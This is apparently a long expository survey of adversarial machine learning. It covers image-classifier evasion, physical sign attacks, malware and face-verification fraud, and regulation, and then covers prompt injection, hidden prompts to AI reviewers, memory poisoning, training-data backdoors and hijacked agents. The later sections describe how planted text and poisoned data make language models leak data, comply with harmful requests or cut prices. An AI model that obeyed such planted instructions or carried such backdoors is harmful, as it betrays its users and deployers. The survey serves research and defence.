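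The results show that deep networks do not remove the weakness in the text classifier itself. But these were laboratory filters, without sender reputation or regular retraining, so the tests did not measure how much spam would get past a large email provider.

### Training on attacks

The most successful defence for image networks resembles the retraining that rescued Lowd and Meek's spam filters. In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two kinds of picture equal importance:

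training loss = ½ × loss on the original picture + ½ × loss on the attacked picture

The researchers recalculated the attack throughout training so that it targeted the current version of the network. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. When they trained the network with random noise instead, the error rate on attacked digits was 86% to 90%. After adversarial training, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

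A network trained this way has practised against only one attack. Madry and colleagues set a harder target in 2018, which Rosenberg and colleagues also describe. For each picture, the training program looks for the worst change within the limit, usually by taking several gradient steps. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that worst case:

choose the network's weights to minimise the average, over all pictures, of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause

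As in Dalvi and colleagues' game, the defender prepares for the attacker's best move. The search for that move is only approximate, so a stronger attack may still find changes that training missed.

Many other defences failed soon after publication, often because they had only made the gradient hard to use. Defensive distillation, proposed in 2016, was a training method that left a network's gradients close to zero. Attackers got past it by training a substitute with useful gradients, then using inputs that fooled the substitute against the defended network, as Biggio and colleagues had done with PDF detectors. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven depended on obscured gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

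Programs that try to detect altered pictures had a similar history. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such a detector can work if the attacker has to act first, because the altered pictures then share a pattern that the detector can learn. An attacker who knows about the detector can design pictures that fool both it and the classifier, and Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors this way in 2017. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, whose designers had tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

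### Where image robustness stands in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was a response to these failures. It tests every defence with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so designers cannot choose a weak one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three standard tests. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 on the two CIFAR tests, which use tiny pictures in 10 or 100 categories, and by up to 4/255 on ImageNet.

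| Test | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

This is progress, since an undefended network gets almost nothing right under such attacks. But even on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three, the best defence fails on a quarter of the pictures after changes of about 3%. Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Part of the gap between the first two columns reflects different network designs, but Bunzel still found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 when comparing models of the same or a similar design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the records had stood for about two years by July 2026.

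They also apply to only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models against several kinds and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. An attacker might, for example, change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) introduced a new attack of this kind. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, it succeeded in 455 cases where the standard few-pixel attack had failed, and failed in 263 where the standard attack had succeeded. Evaluations that used only the standard attack had therefore overestimated those models' robustness.

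## Deep learning in high-risk settings and the incentive to attack it

Companies adopted deep learning before networks were robust, even where mistakes can cause financial loss or death. Deep networks now classify road signs, screen medical scans for disease, sort email attachments for malware checks and verify identities from faces. Lowd and Meek warned in *Adversarial Learning* that "as classifiers become more widely deployed, the incentive for defeating them increases". They pointed to spammers who were already disguising their messages, which shows that an incentive existed in 2005 but not that it grows with deployment.

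In the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marcus Comiter imagined a terrorist who paralyses a city's traffic by sticking $1.50 worth of tape on stop signs, which self-driving cars then mistake for green lights. He thought the military, the police and content moderators were becoming more vulnerable as they handed critical tasks to AI.

The argument that deep learning has made attacks more attractive has four premises: each success is worth more to the attacker, attackers can test their inputs more easily, many products share components that fail together, and fewer people check the results. Each premise is true in some settings and doubtful in others.

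### What an attacker gains

For an attacker who wants money, the sum is roughly

expected profit = number of attempts × (chance of success × gain per success − cost per attempt) − cost of developing the attack

Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop and $10 per attempt, and works one time in five. If each success brings in $100, an average attempt earns $10, and the attacker needs 2,000 attempts to break even. If each success brings in $10,000, eleven attempts are enough. Wider deployment increases the number of possible attempts, and higher stakes can increase the gain from each success. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison and the attacker's other options. A criminal will pass up a profitable attack if another method pays better.

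"High-risk" describes the harm to the victim, which may not match the attacker's gain. A car that misses a stop sign can kill somebody, but few people would profit from that. A fraudster who fools a bank's face check gets the money that the bank loses. The premise that higher stakes bring attackers larger gains is therefore strongest for fraud and malware, and much weaker for driving, where it depends on attackers who want to cause harm for its own sake.

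### Road signs and lane markings

The best-known experiment in this field used a real stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues looked for a pattern of black and white stickers that would fool a classifier across many photographs of the sign, taken at different distances and angles. The classifier labeled the stickered sign a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the laboratory images and misclassified it in 84.8% of the video frames the team filmed from a moving car.

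This was a laboratory demonstration on a classifier, which receives a picture of a sign and only has to name it. Cars more often use object detectors, which must also find the sign in the scene. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several studies in which signs like these posed no danger to detectors.

Tests on real products soon followed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that specially printed signs consistently fooled the sign recognition in a commercial car under real driving conditions. That year, the Chinese company Tencent put three small stickers on a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot treated them as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because drivers can take over at any time and should always be ready to.

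In 2020 the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to speed up. The final version of this attack used plain tape with no computed pattern.

Each of these tests involved one make of car or one supplier's camera. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. To hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars, they chose methods that had already transferred between academic models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

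Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that commercial systems remember a sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the camera might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, the probability that the car misses the sign is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because the car needs to detect the fake sign only once. If the chance of detection is 10% at each of the ten moments, the probability of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

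Recalculating earlier results with this memory included lowered the success rates of some hiding attacks from a reported 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Fake signs remain the more serious problem, but the road tests of the four cars did not cover them.

Newer laboratory work may make attacks easier. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes simple black or white stickers that can go on many different signs, so an attacker would not have to design a pattern for each sign.

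The number of possible targets has grown. Wang and colleagues found camera-based sign recognition in cars from 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and Waymo's robotaxis gave more than 14 million rides in 2025. But Comiter's terrorist would need stickers that work on many different systems, and the evidence suggests that these are hard to make. Covering the stop sign would be simpler and would work on both human drivers and every automated system.

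### Medical images and billing

The financial motive is clearer in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues trained three networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in pictures of skin. In the laboratory, white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of all three to zero. In a 2019 article in *Science*, they pointed out that American doctors and hospitals often earn more for a more serious diagnosis, and that some already exaggerate diagnoses when they bill insurers. If an insurer used a network to decide whether a scan justified an expensive treatment, a dishonest clinic would have a reason to alter the scan.

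Raff, Benaroch and Farris object in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that anyone who can secretly change a scan could more easily change the patient's record. This is a good answer to fears about outside hackers, but a weaker one when the attacker is the clinic that takes the scans, since an insurer's software might catch a false record that did not match the scan. But the clinic could still submit a genuine scan of a sicker patient, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

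Hospital staff might also want to fool the software that looks for improper access to patient records. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examined a published laboratory attack in which a doctor or nurse made extra record requests to disguise an improper one. When the attacker knew the full access log, all the extra requests and 77% of the improper ones escaped detection. When the attacker knew only 30% of the log, 25% of the extra requests and 70% of the improper ones did.

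Even 30% was generous, since it amounted to almost 25,000 record requests a week, and a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about perhaps 140. The attacker also needed full access to the detection software, which doctors and nurses would not normally have.

By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. Raff and colleagues note that health institutions do not yet seem to suffer from attacks on medical AI. Criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks files until the hospital pays.

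### Malware scanners

Malware writers gain directly from evasion and have always studied the scanners they need to evade. In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber examined Cylance's antivirus program, which relied on a learned model. They found that it also contained a list of trusted programs, meant to prevent false positives. When they copied text from a popular online game on the list and added it to the end of malicious files, the scanner accepted as safe all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

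The researchers tested their attack on a real product, which Cylance changed after they published their findings. Raff and colleagues point out that the researchers had rediscovered the good word attack on spam filters. Spammers had to send thousands of test messages to find good words, but Skylight could reverse-engineer the program on its own computers because antivirus companies sell their software to anyone.

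A more recent test involved Gmail's malware detection. Running the best detectors on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first checks for known malware, then identifies the file type and sends the file to a suitable scanner, such as one that specialises in PDFs. One of the programs that identify the type is Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika instead of the malware detectors. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that is not designed for PDFs.

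Researchers fooled Magika, a neural network Google had published for anyone to use, in 90% of cases by changing only 13 bytes. Gmail ran the network with the same weights, so the researchers had white-box access to part of a product with more than a billion users. Working with Gmail staff, they also got malware samples through the whole system.

They then developed a defended version, which Google put into service. Against it, even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. That is a large improvement, but malware writers are not limited to 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues therefore admit that the number of changed bytes is only a rough measure of an attack's difficulty.

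### Face verification

The clearest examples of criminals attacking deep learning for money come from face verification. Starting in 2018, two fraudsters in China bought or collected high-quality photos of other people and used a deepfake app to make the faces blink and move. Eykholt and colleagues report that the pair used a modified phone that bypassed its camera and fed the video straight into a government tax system's identity check. They set up a shell company under the false identities and issued fake tax invoices. According to Raff and colleagues, they obtained $77 million.

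Similar crimes have continued. In 2024 the security company Group-IB reported more than 1,100 attempts to get past one Indonesian lender's identity check with AI-altered photographs. In May 2025 police in Vietnam announced the arrest of a gang they accused of using AI-generated faces to pass banks' biometric checks and laundering about $38 million through bank accounts.

These criminals gave the system a convincing fake of what it was designed to recognize, instead of adding invisible noise to a picture. Matsumoto and colleagues had done the same with fake fingerprints before deep learning. These crimes still count as evasion attacks, and they show that criminals will target a learned system when fooling it can bring them a large sum. The opportunities are also growing quickly. India's national identity system handled about 194 million face checks in July 2025, more than three times as many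 as a year earlier.

### Testing, shared components and human checks

How easily attackers can test a system depends on how the company delivers it, and deep learning has not made testing easier in general. Attackers can take apart an antivirus program, download Magika or try a face-verification app as often as the app allows. They have far less access to the software that protects a company's network. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that companies do not design network intrusion detectors for outsiders to query.

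A company can also accidentally reveal information that helps attackers. The email security company Proofpoint used to include its spam filter's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers sent many emails, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of the filter. They then used the copy to write messages that got past the original. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because Proofpoint's other defences still worked.

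Testing can also expose an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues ran a standard black-box attack on an ordinary image network 100 times, and it needed an average of 63 queries to change a label. Each query was a slightly altered copy of the same picture, so a simple program that stored the last 50 queries and looked for close matches stopped 76 of the 100 attacks before they succeeded. It stopped 87 when the network had also had adversarial training.

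An attacker can hide the pattern by sending unrelated pictures in between. With enough of them, the attack almost always succeeded, though it took many more queries. Eykholt and colleagues also tested only one user at a time. A criminal with hundreds of accounts would be harder to detect, and someone who owns a copy of the product can test it without sending any queries.

The premise about shared components holds when the components are identical, but it is much less reliable when they are only similar. Gmail used the weights Google had published, so an attack that worked on those weights also worked on Gmail. Many companies build image systems on networks that others have trained on ImageNet, so attackers can make a good guess at part of the design. Yet Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which attacks with such partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100%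 for white-box attacks. The 28 failures on commercial cars fit this pattern.

The tax fraud worked partly because software had replaced a clerk who might have asked to see the person. Raff and colleagues recommend in-person registration for such systems. Most cars with sign recognition still have a driver, however, and a doctor usually looks at the scan as well as the software's result. Robotaxis have no driver, so they are the setting where the lack of a human check could soon matter much more.

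### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The main objection to the incentive argument is that criminals have easier methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. A smaller group seemed designed to evade the detector, using blurred or cropped logos and misspelled words. Apruzzese and colleagues comment that such tricks are decades old but still work on modern systems.

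This is good evidence about what many phishers do, but the sample has a serious gap because it contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. If a skilled attacker had optimised a page until the detector confidently accepted it, the experts would never have seen it. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers conclude in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Apruzzese and colleagues also give evidence about the cost of attacks. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. However, the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, since people's time costs money too. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from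 leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the attacker's labour.

They also describe Facebook's spam detection, in which a deep network is the last of several layers. Earlier layers block automated accounts and other large-scale abuse, so few events reach the network. The system also delays its response, which makes it hard for spammers to tell what triggered it. Few academic experiments include these defenses.

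### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not build robust models at all. They compare the expected cost of errors, per input, for an ordinary model and a robust one:

ordinary model = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The equations assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs.

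If both kinds of error do equal harm, the two models perform equally well when z = A × p. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, a loss of 0.95 points. Image models usually lose much more. In Bunzel's comparison of networks on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 7.6 points. With a loss that large, attacks would have to make up 8% of all inputs for the robust model to be worth using.

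High-risk settings differ because a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. The table shows how much more harm it would have to do, using the same equations with an accuracy of 95% and a loss of 7.6 points.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary error |
|---|---|
| 8% | the same |
| 1% | 9 times as much |
| 0.1% | 87 times as much |
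| 0.01% | 870 times as much |

A bank that loses $50 on an average mistake and $50,000 on an average fraud would be better off with the robust model in every row. The case for robustness is weaker in practice, because the equations leave out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount of computing. The equations also understate how often robust models fail under attack.

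Raff and colleagues therefore prefer cheaper measures, such as requiring customers to register before they use a model, retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of its decisions. They make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models become part of other people's products. They also consider robust methods one of the few real options for products like Cylance's, which attackers can take apart.

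These exceptions cover much of what people mean by high-risk settings, so the two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Raff and colleagues also expect the danger to grow, because as companies fix their ordinary security problems, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### What surveys and incident records miss

Many companies would not notice such an attack. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found only six ready to assign staff to the problem. One interviewee said the problem "looks futuristic". Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure against manipulation, and some companies expected their suppliers to deal with it.

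*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), another interview study, found that most participants did not understand the threats well enough to secure their systems. Some confused evasion with the theft of cryptographic keys. Yet the interviews also found evidence of partly automated fraud against working systems. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks are much more common than many practitioners realise, and that researchers mostly study evasion while practitioners worry more about poisoning and stolen models.

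Public records probably undercount attacks. When malware gets past a scanner, the scanner logs the file as clean. A bank that loses money to a fake face will probably record the loss as identity fraud, and has little reason to tell the press how the criminals did it. The AI Incident Database depends on published reports, so the absence of adversarial examples from it is only weak evidence that nobody uses them.

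Other lists make attacks look more common than they are. Raff and colleagues examined eight well-known "real-world" cases, most of them from a collection kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Only the Chinese tax fraud was a crime in which people tried to profit by fooling a model. Most of the others were experiments or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company affected. Security companies such as Group-IB also sell protection against the attacks they count.

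The evidence supports the claim that some systems have become more attractive to attack. It is strongest for face verification, where attackers can gain money and software has replaced a person, and for malware scanners that attackers can study on their own computers. It is weak for road signs and medical images, because the attacker gains little or has an easier alternative.

Nobody has the figures to show whether attackers target these systems more often than before. A fair measure would be the number of attacks per use. If face checks and frauds both triple, there are more victims, but each check is no more likely to be an attack.

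### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates a legal duty to resist these attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. Its fourth paragraph covers errors and faults. Its fifth covers deliberate attacks and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples.

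These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before the deadline, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include AI in law enforcement, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

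A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The Act also leaves out most of the settings where attackers have the clearest motives. Its list of high-risk uses does not include malware scanners or spam filters. It specifically excludes face verification used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, the kind of system the tax fraudsters defeated. Separate vehicle-safety laws cover cars, and since July 2024 the EU has required makers of all new cars to show that they manage cybersecurity risks.

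Even for the systems it covers, Article 15 does not specify how much robustness is required. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify several shortcomings in its wording and call for standards and benchmarks that fit the research. A benchmark based only on tiny changes to images would not have revealed the weaknesses behind the attacks that used tape on the 35 mph sign and fake faces in China.

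The United States has no equivalent general law. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives companies a common vocabulary for attacks and describes possible defences, but it is voluntary guidance.

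## Planted text and poisoned data in language models, 2022 to 2026

In the early 2020s, search engines, browsers and email programs began to include large language models, which continue a given text with an answer, a summary or a command to another program. Anyone who could add text to a model's input had a new way to influence its output.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. When somebody asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and only its training makes the model treat the parts differently. A sentence on the page that addresses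 the assistant can therefore change the answer, just as the user's request does.

In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection, after an older attack on databases in which a visitor types a command into a box meant for something like a surname. Programmers prevent the database attack by sending commands and data separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate channel for data.

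In the first prompt injection attacks, people typed the instructions into a chatbot themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could inject instructions without talking to the model, by planting them in material it was likely to retrieve later. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools.

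### Good words, stuffed keywords and planted instructions

Up to a point, the attack follows the same steps as padding a spam message or stuffing a page with keywords.

| Step | Good word attack | Keyword stuffing | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider writes | An email | A web page | An email, page or document |
| How the system uses it | Adds up the weights of the words | Counts words that match the search | Processes it together with the user's request |
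| What the extra text does | Lowers the spam score | Raises the page's score | Changes the task the model carries out |
| Result | The spam reaches the inbox | The page ranks higher | Anything the model can write or do |

The attacks in the third row differ in how predictable they are. Adding "meeting" to the pills advertisement lowered its score by 3 whatever the other words were, but a planted instruction has no fixed weight and may work in one conversation and fail in the next. An attacker therefore cannot calculate how much text is enough, but can write the instruction in plain language without first sending thousands of test messages to find the right words.

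A spam filter can only deliver or block a message, and a person still has to read the advertisement and buy the product. An assistant with access to other programs, called an agent, can open links, send email or place orders. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that a hijacked agent could extract emails, steal personal data or access passwords. The harm planted text can do depends mainly on what the user has connected to the agent.

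### Hidden notes to AI reviewers

Some researchers now use chatbots to help review papers submitted to journals and conferences. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions to these chatbots in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) examined 18 such manuscripts. The simplest instructions asked for a positive review, and the most elaborate gave the chatbot a detailed framework for its evaluation.

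One defence was that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. An author who only wanted to catch such reviewers could have asked the chatbot to include an odd but harmless phrase. Lin allows that motives probably varied, from copying a trick without much thought to deliberate manipulation.

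Eighteen manuscripts are very few for a server that receives tens of thousands a month. The true number may be higher, since authors can hide an instruction in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before they publish. Lin's count also covers only attempts, not whether any paper got a better review. In experiments, *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It.* (2025) manipulated AI-assisted reviews by combining hidden text with cues that signal a change of topic and refining the wording over several rounds.

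Publishers' policies affect which reviewers a hidden instruction in a manuscript can mislead. Elsevier bans AI in peer review, so the instruction can influence only reviewers who break its rules. Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it, so the instruction could also mislead reviewers who follow the rules.

### Search answers and assistants' memories

Site owners who once built link farms to climb search rankings now also want AI search tools to recommend them. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT's search tool was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. The newspaper had built a fake product page for a camera, and ChatGPT gave a positive but balanced opinion of the camera. When the page included a hidden instruction to be favourable, ChatGPT's opinion was entirely positive, even when the page also contained bad reviews.

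Attackers can sometimes mislead a language model just by publishing a false statement. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, although Anthropic's Claude was not. The subject was so obscure that his page had almost no competition. The tools that repeated the claim summarised the page correctly but should not have treated it as reliable. Better separation of instructions from data would not have helped, because the page contained no instructions.

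Microsoft (2026) described a method with a longer-lasting effect. Many assistants now have a memory, a list of facts and preferences that they use in later conversations. Some companies have put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or in emails. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, telling it to write a summary and also to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

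In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Website owners can get the buttons from free tools advertised as a way to increase a site's presence in AI memory. Microsoft compares the practice to search spam.

Microsoft counted attempts to bias assistants, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, previously reported tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. But the count is good evidence that ordinary companies are making such attempts, much as ordinary Amazon sellers paid for reviews.

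A planted memory resembles poisoning more than evasion because it keeps affecting answers after the page is gone. But it changes only one person's assistant, and the user can delete it. It is also hard to defend against because the request arrives where the user usually types, so the assistant would normally treat it as the user's own. Microsoft adds that an assistant that treats a whole website as reliable may also rely on what strangers write in its comment section.

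### How many poisoned documents a model needs

An attacker can also plant text before a company trains its model, since much of the training data comes from the public web. Until 2025, researchers usually measured such poisoning as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of it.

Developers often use about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model), so a model with twenty times as many parameters gets twenty times as much text. If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of that text, larger models would be harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows in proportion to the training text in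 *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The table converts 0.1% into a number of documents using the average length of their poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
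| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues trained models of all four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They ran every set-up three times and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, for 72 models in all.

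The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The reason is not certain. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the greater amount of clean text. The trigger's absence from clean text probably matters too. In the SpamBayes experiment, the attack messages had to outweigh the legitimate mail that contained "subcommittee". If no legitimate message had contained the word, a few attack messages would have pushed its spam score close to 1, however much legitimate mail the filter had been trained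 on. Likewise, clean web text contains almost no evidence about what should follow a phrase that never appears in it.

The result is consistent with Kearns and Li's theory, which limits how much a given share of bad examples can raise a learner's average error. A backdoor hardly changes this average because ordinary users never type the trigger.

The fixed number makes an attack much more practical, because one person could write 250 web pages, while writing 155,000 would be a major project. A larger training set also offers more places to plant them. Even poisoning a fixed percentage of the data may have been feasible, though. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, equal to about 0.27% of one widely used training collection.

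The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed fixed in two other settings. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. The other was fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. There the trigger made Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For Llama, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

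Souly and colleagues did not show that outsiders could poison a finished product this way. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows, and earlier studies of this were inconclusive. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to a criminal, and a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent stealing a file under certain conditions, might need more documents. The attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer applies to its training data.

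### Agents with access to email and money

OpenAI launched personal agents called dots in September 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always on, each with its own computer and access to the apps its user connects. They can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Meta offers a rival called Muse.

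These agents can increase both the number of successful attacks and the attacker's gain from each one. The people behind the Storm botnet needed about 12.5 million emails for each order, because a person had to read the advertisement, believe it and pay. An agent that processes all incoming mail may read the email for its user and, if the user has allowed it, make payments. Suppose one recipient in a hundred has such an agent and a planted instruction works on one agent in a thousand. A million emails would then produce ten successes, compared with 0.08 orders at Storm's rate. The agent rates are invented, and spam filters would block most of the emails, but the attack could be worthwhile even at a very low success rate.

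Attackers could also gain information. OpenAI warns that a hijacked agent with access to a user's email could look for bank statements and pass them on. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The researchers wrote an email that looked like routine office correspondence but contained instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to send an employee's name and address to an outside website. The attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee.

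OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test, involving actual purchases, on a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs had built the machine, and an AI agent set its prices and ordered its stock. An automated attacker, a model trained to find such weaknesses, first practised on a simulation of the agent. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation served the same purpose as the substitute classifiers that earlier attackers trained.

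Hed Kovetz, co-founder of the security company Silverfort, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love an AI agent's help but does not trust any agent on the market with his email or bank details. He thinks technology companies released them without enough security. Kovetz has a commercial interest in that opinion, but the vending machine test supports his concern.

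### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from the developer and user over anything in a retrieved document. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested early defences of this kind, and OpenAI later developed the idea into what it called an instruction hierarchy.

OpenAI built its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to strengthen this training. It trained GPT-Red by rewarding it whenever an attack succeeded, and rewarded a group of defending models for resisting attacks while still completing their tasks. Adversarial training for image networks works on the same principle, but GPT-Red searches for persuasive text instead of changes to pixels. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of one set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then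 used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

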